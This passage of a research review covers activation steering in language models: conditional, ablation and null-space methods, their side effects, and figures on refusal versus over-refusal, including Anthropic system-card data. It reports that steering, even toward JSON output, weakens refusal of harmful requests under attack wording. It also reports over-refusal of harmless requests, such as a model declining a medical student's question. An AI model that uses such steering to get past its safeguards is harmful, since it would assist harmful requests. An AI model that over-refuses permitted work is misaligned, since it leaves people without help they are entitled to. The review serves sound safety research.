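In six of the seven models, the correct refusal rate was 7 to 16 points lower with conditional steering than with steering every request. Conditional steering raised over-refusal by at most 6.6 points over the unsteered level. If the detector's errors were independent of the model's, the Hermes figures would imply that the detector fired on about 81% of harmful prompts and 1.5% of harmless ones.

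This was an easy test for a detector because the harmless prompts, such as a request to name two countries that use the euro, were clearly different from SORRY-Bench prompts. The training prompts also came from Alpaca and from machine-written variations on SORRY-Bench, so the condition vector may partly reflect a difference in style between the two datasets. The results therefore don't show how the method would handle the Python question.

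Another experiment suggests that similar requests are harder to separate. Lee and colleagues reversed the condition so that a model would answer questions on one topic and refuse all others. This worked better for hate speech, which differs sharply in meaning from the other topics, than for legal opinions.

### Pushing harmless requests away from refusal

A method that only adds refusals can't correct the wrongful refusals the model already makes. *SCANS* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2024) therefore steers in both directions. It adds a refusal vector if its detector classes a request as harmful and subtracts the same vector if not.

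Their detector appends a willing reply such as "Sure" to the request and measures how the activation changes between the end of the request and the end of the reply. It compares this change with the average change for 64 harmful examples. It classifies the request as harmless if the similarity, averaged over the middle and later layers, is below a threshold. The table shows the results on XSTest and MMLU.

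| Model | Refusal rate | Over-refusal rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% → 93.5% | 58.0% → 9.2% | 47.2% → 40.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 99.5% → 97.5% | 34.4% → 7.2% | 53.6% → 53.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 88.0% → 87.0% | 20.8% → 5.6% | 49.9% → 46.8% |
| Vicuna 13B | 98.0% → 93.5% | 16.8% → 9.2% | 55.8% → 55.0% |

Over-refusal fell by much more than correct refusal did in all four models, and on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, correct refusal rose. For Gemma, correct refusal rose from 80% to 91.1%, while over-refusal fell from 19.2% to 10.4%. The hard subset of OR-Bench remained difficult. Llama 2 7B still refused 60.2% of the harmless prompts in that subset, down from 91.1%.

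The method lowers MMLU scores because it subtracts the refusal vector from the model's activations on every request, including exam questions. Llama 2 7B lost 6.7 points, although both 13B models lost less than one.

On XSTest, the steered Llama 2 7B model makes about as many errors as the detector. Cao and colleagues report that the detector has 95% recall and 87.5% precision, so it catches 190 of the 200 unsafe questions and wrongly flags about 27 of the 250 safe ones. After steering, the model answers 13 unsafe questions and refuses 23 safe ones. Changing the steering strength from 1.5 to 4 moves either error rate by at most 3 points, far less than changing the detector's threshold does.

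| Threshold | Refusal rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 71.0% | 3.6% |
| 0.75 | 93.5% | 9.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.5% | 33.2% |
| 0.65 | 99.5% | 46.0% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 65.2% |

The trade-off remains, but it now depends on how well the detector separates requests. Cao and colleagues used these results to help choose the threshold of 0.75 for their main comparison, so that comparison may somewhat overstate performance at that setting.

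Steering in both directions makes the detector's misses more dangerous. The unsteered model refused every unsafe question in XSTest, but the steered model answered 29% of them at a threshold of 0.80, because the method had pushed it away from refusing. If the method only added refusals, a miss would leave the model's original refusal in place.

### When the detector and the model make the same mistakes

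*Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that the detector's errors are related to the model's. Its system, SafeSwitch, uses two probes on the model's activations. The first estimates the probability that a request is harmful, and the second estimates the probability that the model will comply. SafeSwitch multiplies the two and intervenes if the product is above 0.5. For example, if the first estimate is 0.9, SafeSwitch intervenes when the second is 0.8 (a product of 0.72) but not when it is 0.2 (0.18).

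The intervention replaces the weights that turn the last activation into token probabilities with a version trained to refuse and explain why. This isn't activation steering in the strict sense, but the same detector could control a steering vector, and its errors would matter in the same way.

On Llama 3.1 8B, SafeSwitch raised the refusal rate on SORRY-Bench from 41.9% to 93.4%. The model's score fell from 73.5 to 62.5 on a test of harmless requests that look harmful, where a higher score means fewer wrongful refusals. With the refusal weights always on, it would have fallen to 36.5. The score fell by 9 to 23.5 points across all four models tested, while accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, barely changed. The invented example has the same pattern, with almost no loss on ordinary questions and a large loss on borderline ones.

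Han and colleagues also found that the probes were generally less accurate on the categories of harmful request that the model was more likely to answer. The probes wrongly flagged some harmless questions, including ones about historical events and violent games. A detector with such errors still improves the trade-off, but it helps least with the harmful requests that the model is most likely to answer.

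### Removing only what is specific to over-refusal

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, apply the same edit to every request, without a detector. They compute two difference-in-means vectors, using the model's mean activation on ordinary harmless requests as the baseline for both. They subtract this baseline from the mean activation on harmful requests to get the true refusal vector, and from the mean activation on harmless OR-Bench prompts that the model tends to refuse to get the false refusal vector.

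Ablating the false refusal vector as it stands removes many correct refusals too. In Llama 2 7B, it raised compliance with harmful requests from 2.3% to 46.1%. Wang and colleagues therefore first subtract the part of the false refusal vector w that lies along the true refusal direction v:

w′ = w − λ(v·w)v

With λ = 1, the new vector w′ is at right angles to v, so ablating it leaves an activation's component along v unchanged. With λ = 0, w′ is the original false refusal vector.

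The earlier toy model, which refuses when harm and alarm add up to more than 4, shows what λ does. Subtracting the yoga request (0, 0) from the car request (4, 3) and dividing by the length of the result gives the true refusal direction, v = (0.8, 0.6). Subtracting the yoga request from the Python question gives w = (0, 5). The dot product of v and w is 3, so full subtraction gives w′ = (0, 5) − 3 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−2.4, 3.2). The table shows the sums of harm and alarm after ablating w′ for three values of λ.

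| Request | No edit | λ = 0 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the boss's car | 7 | 4 | 6.7 | 7 |
| Empty a relative's savings account | 4 | 3 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Kill a Python process | 5 | 0 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| List the benefits of yoga | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With λ = 0, the model answers both harmful requests. With λ = 1, it refuses both but still wrongly refuses the Python question, because part of what makes that question alarming also lies along v. With λ = 0.8, it responds correctly to all four.

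Llama 2 7B behaves similarly when someone asks how to cut the heads off fish they are cooking. With λ = 1, it refuses. With λ = 0.8, it agrees to help but warns that this could harm the fish's health. With λ = 0.6, it gives instructions. Across the test sets, lowering λ made all the models more compliant with harmless requests. It also made them more compliant with harmful ones, although the effect on Llama 2 13B was much smaller.

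The next table shows results with full subtraction. The harmless prompts come from the hard subset of OR-Bench.

| Model | Refusal rate | Over-refusal rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 96.8% → 97.7% | 39.1% → 25.8% | 52.9% → 52.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.9% → 93.9% | 72.7% → 52.4% | 66.9% → 66.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4% → 94.6% | 85.2% → 34.4% | 47.6% → 47.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 98.4% → 97.7% | 94.5% → 73.3% | 53.6% → 53.3% |
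| Llama 2 70B | 97.7% → 99.2% | 95.3% → 69.5% | 63.8% → 63.4% |

Over-refusal fell in every model. MMLU accuracy changed little, partly because Wang and colleagues discarded candidate vectors that changed the model's first-token probabilities too much. The false refusal vector also came from OR-Bench, and the benefit was much smaller on OKTest, another set of harmless questions with alarming words. Compliance on OKTest rose by 1 to 6 points in three models and fell by 1 point in the other two. This fits Maskey and colleagues' finding that over-refusals differ by task.

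Wang and colleagues compare their ablation method with SCANS on Llama 2 7B, taking the SCANS results from the SCANS paper. With ablation, the model answered none of the unsafe XSTest questions and 85.2% of the safe ones, while with SCANS it answered 6.5% and 91.8%. Neither method is better on both rates, but MMLU accuracy was higher with ablation, at 47.2%, than with SCANS, at 40.5%.

### Letting the activation set the strength

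A third approach makes the edit depend on the activation. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) replace the fixed steering vector with Δh, the product of a learned matrix Δ and the activation h. They choose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless requests and close to a refusal vector for harmful ones.

The first condition uses the null space of the harmless activations, which is the set of directions perpendicular to all of them. Suppose these activations are (2, 0) and (3, 0). Both have a second coordinate of zero, so a steering matrix that depends only on that coordinate adds nothing to either. If a harmful request has the activation (2, 1) and the refusal vector is (0, 5), the matrix can multiply the second coordinate by 5, which adds the full refusal vector to the harmful request's activation.

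With real models, Sheng and colleagues find the null space from the activations of many harmless prompts and then fit Δ to the harmful ones by least squares. The guarantee covers only activations in the space that the harmless sample spans. A wrongly refused request outside that space, such as (2, 0.4) in the example, would receive (0, 2), or 40% of the full edit. When there are more prompts than dimensions, their activations will usually vary at least slightly in every direction. A usable null space then has to include directions with little variation, so the edit is only approximately zero.

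*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the strength of an existing steering method for each token. At each layer, a classifier estimates the probability h that an activation comes from text with the unwanted property, and the method moves the activation a fraction h of the way to its steered value. If full steering would add (3, 4), a token with h = 0.9 gets (2.7, 3.6) and one with h = 0.02 gets (0.06, 0.08).

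The classifier learns from 32 unwanted examples and 32 controls that steering should leave alone. The choice of controls affects over-refusal. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model towards refusing to discuss bananas, their controls had the same structure as the banana sentences but were about other subjects, such as the scientific name of the domestic cat. By the same logic, a classifier meant to protect the Python question from steering would need controls with alarming wording.

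They also compared their method with earlier conditional methods, but tested them on toxic language rather than refusal. For each method, they chose the setting with the lowest toxicity that kept MMLU accuracy within 3% of the original model's and perplexity (the model's error in predicting ordinary text) within 5%. The table shows the resulting toxicity scores (lower is better).

| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
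|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Fixed vector, all inputs | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Condition vector (Lee and colleagues) | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Null space (Sheng and colleagues) | 11.4% | 6.9% | 16.3% |
| Fixed vector, scaled by token | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

The fixed vector worked better on all three models when it was scaled. On Gemma, the two earlier methods did worse than steering every input, and the null-space method also did worse on Qwen2.5 7B, so conditional steering doesn't guarantee a better trade-off. The comparison may be unfair to the null-space method, which was designed for refusal and has far more parameters to learn from such small samples. The comparison also doesn't measure over-refusal, so it doesn't show which method would best balance the two refusal rates.

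### One vector can still be enough

When a conditional method makes the model refuse fewer harmless requests than a fixed vector does, but just as many harmful ones, the fixed vector's trade-off curve can't have been a limit on what the model can do. The improvement also shows that harmful requests can be told apart from at least some of the harmless ones that the fixed vector would have made the model refuse.

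This doesn't show that the vector acts on helpfulness and harmlessness separately. SCANS moves all requests along the same refusal vector, in one direction or the other. In the toy model, a perfect detector could add 2 to the savings request and subtract 2 from the Python question, changing their sums from 4 and 5 to 6 and 3. The model would then treat both correctly, even though it still decides by a single sum. The detector could even be a separate program that reads the text of the request without using the model's activations, in which case the result would be no evidence about what the steered model represents.

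Wang and colleagues' ablation is better evidence of several directions, because it needs no detector and still reduces over-refusal much more than correct refusal. The wrongly refused requests must therefore differ from ordinary ones in some direction other than the true refusal direction. But as in the toy model, both directions could still contribute to a single sum. When they combined the ablation with adding the true refusal vector in Llama 2 7B, the model complied less with both harmful requests and harmless OR-Bench prompts.

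## What steering does to unrelated behaviour

Most of the experiments so far measured refusal and accuracy on a few exams. A steering vector that doesn't change exam scores can still make a model flatter its users, stray from the question or express different political opinions, and researchers won't notice unless they test for these changes. Steering for a purpose unrelated to safety can also make a model comply with harmful requests more often.

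### A broad audit

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They steered each model towards one goal at a time: answering harmful requests, hallucinating less or showing less social bias. They then ran the steered models on 17 datasets, including those unrelated to the goal. These covered science and reasoning questions, common misconceptions, moral dilemmas, political opinions and four social behaviours: agreeing uncritically with the user (sycophancy), favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations unnecessarily.

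Siu and colleagues summarise the side effects as *entanglement*, the root mean square of the changes in all the off-target scores. If steering changes four such scores by +2, −4, 0 and +12 points, the mean of the squares is (4 + 16 + 0 + 144) / 4 = 41, so the entanglement is √41 ≈ 6.4 points. Squaring gives large changes extra weight. It also makes a fall in sycophancy count as much as an equal rise, so entanglement does not show whether the changes were bad.

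Entanglement was below 2% for reasoning, whichever goal the researchers steered towards. It was highest for social behaviours and for moral and political questions, where it exceeded 10% in Llama and reached about 5% in the other two models. In the worst case, a social behaviour score fell by 76%. Tests of reasoning alone would have missed nearly all of these effects, as in Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet.

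Steering towards answering harmful requests affected almost everything tested except expert-level science questions. It made the models more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations. Its effect on moral judgement and on agreement with toxic statements was severe in Llama and negligible in Qwen, which fits Reblitz-Richardson's finding that the refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B is entangled with moral judgement. Some behaviour improved. For example, after Siu and colleagues ablated a difference-in-means direction, Llama and Qwen were less likely to change a text's stance when rephrasing it.

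These results are evidence against a broad version of the single-axis claim, in which harmlessness is one quantity that covers all good conduct. If it were, reducing it should have made all these behaviours worse in every model. Reducing hallucination also had inconsistent side effects, moving Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

Siu and colleagues also divide the improvement in the target behaviour by the entanglement. For answering harmful requests, the two methods based on ablation had ratios between 4.5 and 9.4, so the target changed several times as much as a typical off-target score. For hallucination, the best ratio was only 1.7, and four of the five methods had a negative ratio on Gemma. A negative ratio must mean that the target behaviour got worse on average, because the entanglement is a root mean square and can't be negative. Siu and colleagues instead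 interpret it as more entanglement than improvement.

By default, they discarded candidate vectors that greatly changed the model's predictions on ordinary Alpaca requests. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. They then replaced the filter with Lee and colleagues' conditional method. For harmful requests, this method kept the full effect of unfiltered steering and reduced entanglement to near the filtered level. For hallucination, it was usually more effective than either filtered or unfiltered steering, with slightly more entanglement than filtered steering. It did poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resemble the Alpaca requests used to set the detector's threshold, so steering switched on too often.

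A detector also can't prevent side effects on the inputs that trigger it. When Siu and colleagues used conditional steering to stop Llama from contradicting a supplied text, the model answered some harmful requests it would otherwise have refused, showed much more explicit bias and did worse on moral dilemmas.

The study covers small models, but repeating it on Qwen2.5 1.5B and 3B gave a similar pattern. In all three sizes of Qwen, steering towards harmful answers affected the social behaviours most.

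### Losing the question

A steered model can show the intended trait and still give a useless answer. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits and punctuation habits to impersonating Marie Curie. They compared the steered model with Llama and a GPT-4 model that they had only told to behave that way. Another model graded each reply from 0 to 100 on how well it showed the trait, its relevance to the question and its coherence.

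Steering matched prompting on personality traits, with an average trait score of 90.8 compared with 87.9 for the prompted Llama. It did much worse on public figures, at 51.4 compared with 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a disposition the model already has but can't supply the facts of someone's life. Across all the behaviours, steering averaged 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88.

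The gap probably exaggerates the damage done by careful steering. The averages cover all trials, and the experiments used strengths from 1 to 20, so they may include settings that no developer would choose. For most behaviours, trait scores peaked at low or moderate strengths, while relevance and coherence fell steadily as strength increased and approached zero at the highest strengths. A fairer comparison would use the strength at which the steered model shows each trait about as clearly as the prompted one.

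Some of the damage may also come from noise in the vectors. For a vegan persona, vectors computed from more examples could be applied more strongly before quality collapsed.

An aggregate score can also hide what steering changed. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop study of social bias, reports that steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype in fine-tuned models.

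Steering could make a model seem less biased without reducing how often it produces stereotypes. Suppose a model completes a sentence with a stereotype 50% of the time, with the opposite of the stereotype 30% of the time and with an unrelated word 20% of the time. A common kind of bias score ignores the unrelated words and gives 50 / 80 = 62.5%. If steering cuts the unrelated words to 4% and raises the opposite to 46%, the score falls to 50 / 96 = 52%, although the model still produces the stereotype 50% of the time.

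The study's proposed explanation is that fine-tuning compresses activations into fewer directions, so unrelated behaviours overlap more. If this hypothesis is right, results from pretrained models will overstate how precise steering is in chat models.

### Harmless purposes, weaker refusal

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied two changes a developer might reasonably want: fewer refusals of harmless requests, and answers in JSON, a text format that other software can read. They computed the steering vector for each from harmless data. The JSON vector, for instance, is the mean difference between requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON.

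Both vectors had their intended effects. The share of outputs that were valid JSON rose by 6 to 13 percentage points in the three models tested, and refusals of harmless Alpaca requests fell. The table shows the share of 400 plainly worded harmful requests that led to a harmful reply.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered towards JSON | Steered towards compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 11.5% | 16.0% |
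| Llama 3 8B | 2.0% | 20.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.2% | 15.5% | 25.5% |

The compliance result is expected from the earlier experiments, because the vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed. On Llama 3, the harm far outweighed the benefit, as the over-refusal rate fell only from 2% to zero while harmful replies rose by 36.5 points. The benefit was larger on Gemma, where the over-refusal rate fell from 18% to 1%.

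The JSON result is more surprising, since neither the vector's purpose nor its training data concerns safety. Xiong and colleagues suggest that refusal depends heavily on the first few words of a reply, and that steering makes the usual openings of a refusal less likely. Once a reply begins differently, the model tends to answer. In line with this, steering changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens.

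They also found that steering moved harmful requests towards harmless ones in a two-dimensional map of the activations. About 58% crossed to the harmless side under JSON steering and 61% under compliance steering. This is weaker evidence because the mapping method doesn't preserve distances. The two shares are also nearly equal, although compliance steering caused more harmful replies in every model.

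Part of the loss might come from the JSON format rather than steering, since asking for JSON in the prompt could also discourage the usual refusals. Testing that prompt without steering would show how much steering adds. Xiong and colleagues also cite evidence that steering along even arbitrary directions can weaken refusal, so a drop in refusals does not prove that a vector has anything to do with safety or compliance.

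### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, attribute such losses to overlap between the steering vector and the refusal direction. Suppose a model refuses when an activation's component along the earlier refusal direction, r = (0.6, 0.8), is above 5.5. The harmful activation (5, 5) has a component of 7, so the model refuses. If a developer then adds v = (2, −4), a vector for some unrelated trait, the component changes by v · r = 2 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.8 = −2. It falls to 5, so the model answers.

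Removing the overlap with r from v before adding it should prevent this. Subtracting (v·r)r gives (2, −4) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4), which is at right angles to r. Adding this vector instead leaves the component along r at 7, and the model still refuses.

Li and colleagues tested this account on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, using vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. Steering typically changed the share of unsafe replies to plain harmful requests by less than 15 percentage points. When the requests also contained simple wording meant to discourage refusal, steering with some trait vectors often raised that share by more than 30 points. Steering with others made the models safer.

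In five of the six models, vectors that pointed further away from the refusal direction led to more unsafe replies, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95 for cosine similarity. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, showed no clear relationship. These figures come from the type of attack wording that showed the clearest effect, and the reported significance levels imply only about nine vectors per model. Even so, such strong correlations in five models are unlikely to be due to chance.

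The same overlap seems to affect over-refusal. In the Qwen models, a self-awareness vector that points away from refusal made wrongful refusals less common, while a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which points towards refusal, made them much more common. Developers can therefore unintentionally move a model along the refusal trade-off when they steer with vectors computed for another purpose.

However, overlap with one direction explains only part of the effect. When Li and colleagues removed the overlap from their vectors, the average change in unsafe replies shrank by only 11–25%, depending on the model.

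One explanation is that the measured refusal direction only approximates what the model uses. Suppose refusal in the example really depends on the second coordinate alone. The direction (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.8 with that coordinate, so it would still predict well which vectors weaken refusal. But the original vector lowers the second coordinate by 4 and the cleaned one still lowers it by 2.4, so 60% of the effect remains. Li and colleagues suggest something similar, citing the several refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. They add that later layers might recreate the component removed from the vector.

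### Learning what to remove

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, therefore used optimisation to search for a better direction to remove from each vector, one whose removal preserves refusal of harmful requests. The cleaned vector must still have nearly the same effect on the intended trait, and it must not make the model refuse more harmless requests.

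The table shows the average share of harmful requests that led to unsafe replies. It covers three traits (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness) and seven conditions, one with plain requests and six with attacks.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Steered | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Steered, refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
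| Steered, learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the learned direction worked much better than removing the refusal direction, including against three kinds of attack not used in the optimisation. The cleaned vectors kept 88% of the intended effect on Qwen2.5 14B and had a slightly stronger effect than the original vectors on the other two models. On XSTest, over-refusal was at most 3.2 points higher than without steering.

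Li and Kasneci conclude that the harm comes from a separable part of the steering vector, but the method may work partly by turning each vector into one that also steers towards refusal. With the edited vectors, both Qwen models gave fewer unsafe replies than they did without any steering, whereas removing a harmful part and leaving a neutral one would only restore the original rate. In the example, removing the second coordinate from v = (2, −4) leaves (2, 0), whose dot product with the refusal direction is +1.2, so a vector that weakened refusal now strengthens it. The optimisation rewards this change because its safety objective keeps improving as refusals rise above the unsteered level.

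This makes the limit on over-refusal essential. When Li and Kasneci dropped it for one vector on Llama, over-refusal rose to 13 points above the unsteered rate. When they also dropped the limit on the intended effect, over-refusal rose to 50 points above the unsteered rate, while unsafe replies were only about 2 points lower than with both limits in place. The version that wrongly refused most often would have ranked best on unsafe replies alone.

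### Attention rerouting

Steering makes a model worse at arithmetic, which overlap with refusal can't explain. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) traces much of this loss to the attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a vector called a query and takes its dot product with a vector called a key for every token up to that point. The head scales these dot products to get scores, then uses the exponential function to convert the scores into weights that add up to one.

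Luo and colleagues study steering that adds a vector to the queries instead of to the whole activation. This changes each token's attention score by an amount that depends on its key. Suppose a maths problem contains a price with a score of 3 and two unimportant words with scores of 1 each. The price gets e³ / (e³ + 2e) = 79% of the attention. If steering lowers the price's score by 1 and raises the other two by 0.5, the price's share falls to 45%. Raising all three scores equally would leave the shares unchanged.

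Luo and colleagues call this *attention rerouting*. In one of their examples, a model steered towards power-seeking claimed that a problem didn't state the cost of a pizza, although it did.

Steering the queries works only by changing relative attention scores, so removing every part of the vector that changes them disables most of the intended effect. Luo and colleagues' method, SKOP, instead protects the few tokens that receive most of a head's attention. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of it. SKOP removes the parts of the vector that most affect the difference in score between these important tokens and the rest, but attention can still shift among the important tokens. It corrects only the 20% of heads most prone to harmful rerouting. Like the weighted damage measure of Nguyen and colleagues, SKOP depends on some changes doing more damage than others.

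The table shows results on Llama 3.1 8B, with the benchmark scores averaged over four steering goals.

| | Unsteered | Query steering | Query steering with SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility, scored from 1 to 4 | 1.94 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| Truthful and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 26.2 | 11.5 | 25.0 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
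| School maths (GSM8K) | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |

SKOP kept nearly all of the steering effect and recovered most of the lost accuracy. Luo and colleagues chose the strengths that maximised each target behaviour, so the middle column shows query steering at a damaging setting. But SKOP preserved accuracy better than query steering across the range of strengths they tried. It also did better than the conditional method of Lee and colleagues, which scored 41.8 on school maths and had a weaker effect on every target behaviour.

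Rerouting should matter more in long texts, where many unimportant tokens compete for attention. Luo and colleagues tested this by steering the model to put its replies in quotation marks while it retrieved facts planted in a long passage. With about 1,000 tokens of text, retrieval was nearly perfect with or without steering. With 16,000 tokens, accuracy was 97.8% without steering, 72.6% with query steering and 88.2% with SKOP. Testing only on short exam questions would therefore underestimate the harm steering does when a model works with long documents.

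The recovery is good evidence that rerouting causes much of the loss when steering acts on queries. It is less clear how much rerouting explains the side effects of ordinary activation addition, which also changes keys and everything else the later layers compute. Adding a vector to the whole activation reduced school maths accuracy even further, to 14.0%, but Luo and colleagues don't attribute this drop to rerouting. None of their benchmarks measures refusal of harmful requests, so a vector corrected with SKOP could still make a model less safe.

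### What a sound audit needs

Comparing a steered model only with an unsteered one can't show whether a side effect comes from the vector's content or from the size of the disturbance. An audit can separate the two by adding random vectors of the same length at the same layer and tokens. The JSON vector raised Llama 3 8B's rate of harmful replies by 18 points. If twenty random vectors raised it by 0 to 4 points, something specific to the JSON vector would be weakening refusal. If several raised it by 15 points or more, the main problem would be that the model's refusals are fragile. Random vectors may miss directions that the model uses heavily, so an audit should also include vectors for several unrelated concepts, such as O'Brien and colleagues' philosophy feature.

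Steering methods should be compared at strengths that have the same effect on the target behaviour. Using the same multiplier doesn't ensure this, because vectors differ in length and methods act in different places. If two methods raise a trait score from 40 to 70, the one that loses less accuracy is better, but if one reaches 90 and the other 60, their losses aren't comparable. Reporting side effects at several strengths lets readers compare methods at whatever level of the trait they need.

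Capability tests should include tasks that require several steps or a long context, and free-text replies need separate scores for coherence and relevance. An audit should also report the direction of each side effect, because an average would hide the opposite political shifts in Gemma and Llama. A single bias score could also hide which outputs steering suppressed.

Every audit should test refusal, even if the vector is only meant to change the format of replies. The test needs plain harmful requests, harmful requests reworded to get around refusals, and harmless requests with alarming wording. It also needs samples large enough to detect small losses. If a model answers 10% of harmful requests, a test with 100 such requests has a standard error of 3 percentage points and could easily miss a 5-point rise.

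Li and Kasneci's evaluation is close to this design because it measures unsafe replies, over-refusal and the intended effect for the same vectors. A passing result holds only for the configuration tested, and Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating the safety tests whenever the vector, layers or strength change.

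## What trained and deployed models show

Adding a fixed vector to every request mostly moves a model along a trade-off that its weights set. Training changes the weights, so it could improve how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones. If newer models help with fewer harmful requests and also refuse fewer harmless ones, the trade-off differs between models, even if it limits what steering can do in each one.

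### Successive Claude models

Developers publish some of this evidence in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe its safety tests. Anthropic's cards report a harmless response rate, the share of harmful requests where the reply did not facilitate the harm. Unlike a refusal rate, it counts safe partial answers as successes. The cards also report an over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests about sensitive subjects that the model refused.

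Anthropic revises its test prompts between cards, so each comparison in the table uses figures from a single card. The figures come from Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, its February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.

| Test set | Models | Harmless response rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Opus 4 → Opus 4.1 | 97.27% → 98.76% | 0.05% → 0.08% |
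| February 2026, standard | Opus 4.5 → Opus 4.6 | 99.69% → 99.64% | 0.83% → 0.68% |
| February 2026, harder | Opus 4.5 → Opus 4.6 | 99.28% → 99.18% | 0.83% → 0.04% |
| July 2026, no system prompt | Opus 4.8 → Opus 5 | 97.46% → 96.34% | 0.35% → 0.09% |

None of these successors clearly improved on both rates. Opus 4.1 gave harmful help less than half as often as Opus 4, but the change in over-refusal was within the margin of error. On the harder set, Opus 4.6 nearly eliminated over-refusal, but its harmlessness fell by a small but statistically significant 0.1 points. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, harmlessness and over-refusal both fell, as they would after steering a single model away from refusal.

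Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, which are from different model classes, are the clearest exception to the trade-off. In the July 2026 tests without a system prompt, Fable 5 had a harmless response rate of 96.94% and an over-refusal rate of 0.01%. It did better than Opus 5 on both measures by more than the margins of error, so the two models can't lie on the same trade-off curve.

Whether a group of models appears to face a trade-off also depends on the test. The next table gives the harmless response rate followed by the over-refusal rate for four models on the two sets from February 2026.

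| Model | Standard set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 97.95% / 0.09% | 98.40% / 8.50% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 98.70% / 0.26% | 98.62% / 6.01% |
| Opus 4.6 | 99.64% / 0.68% | 99.18% / 0.04% |
| Opus 4.5 | 99.69% / 0.83% | 99.28% / 0.83% |

On the standard set, the more harmless a model was, the more it over-refused, as Cui and colleagues also found across 32 models. On the harder set, the order almost reversed, and the rank correlation between the two rates fell from 1 to −0.8. Four models are too few to put much weight on either correlation, but the change in Sonnet 4.5 is too large to be chance.

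A likely cause of the reversal is that many of the harder prompts surround a harmless question with an elaborate justification. In one, a medical student describes a hospital placement in detail and then asks for common symptoms of chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 declined, citing the detailed background as a reason for suspicion, and Opus 4.6 answered. The harder set is only in English, while the standard one covers seven languages, but this difference can't explain the reversal because Sonnet 4.5 refused only 0.04% of the harmless English prompts in the standard set.

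This sort of over-refusal has a specific cause, and a developer may be able to train it away without making the model more permissive in general. But trusting the user's framing can also be a weakness. Anthropic found that Opus 5's failures on harmful requests were concentrated in requests that users presented as a mock-up or fiction.

The trade-off still appears in some areas. Anthropic reports that on cyber-related tests in Claude Code, its coding product, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

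Anthropic reported all these figures about its own models, using tests it designed. Many things changed between models, so the figures can't show which change improved a rate. They also can't show how any of these models represents harm or refusal.

### The same model with and without a system prompt

A system prompt, like steering, changes a model's behaviour but not its weights. Anthropic tested four models with no system prompt and then as they run on claude.ai, where the prompt contains safety instructions. The table again gives the harmless response rate followed by the over-refusal rate.

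| Model | No system prompt | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 97.46% / 0.35% | 98.79% / 0.55% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% / 0.09% | 98.54% / 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.65% / 0.59% | 99.20% / 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% / 0.01% | 98.51% / 0.49% |

Harmlessness and over-refusal rates both rose in all four models. Each point of extra harmlessness came with 0.15 to 0.37 points of extra over-refusal, compared with 1.1 points for the safety prompt that O'Brien and colleagues gave Phi-3 Mini. The test sets are too different to conclude that newer models gain harmlessness with less over-refusal. For Opus 5, some of the change may also come from written reasoning, because the claude.ai figures cover only replies with reasoning switched on, while the other figures average over both settings.

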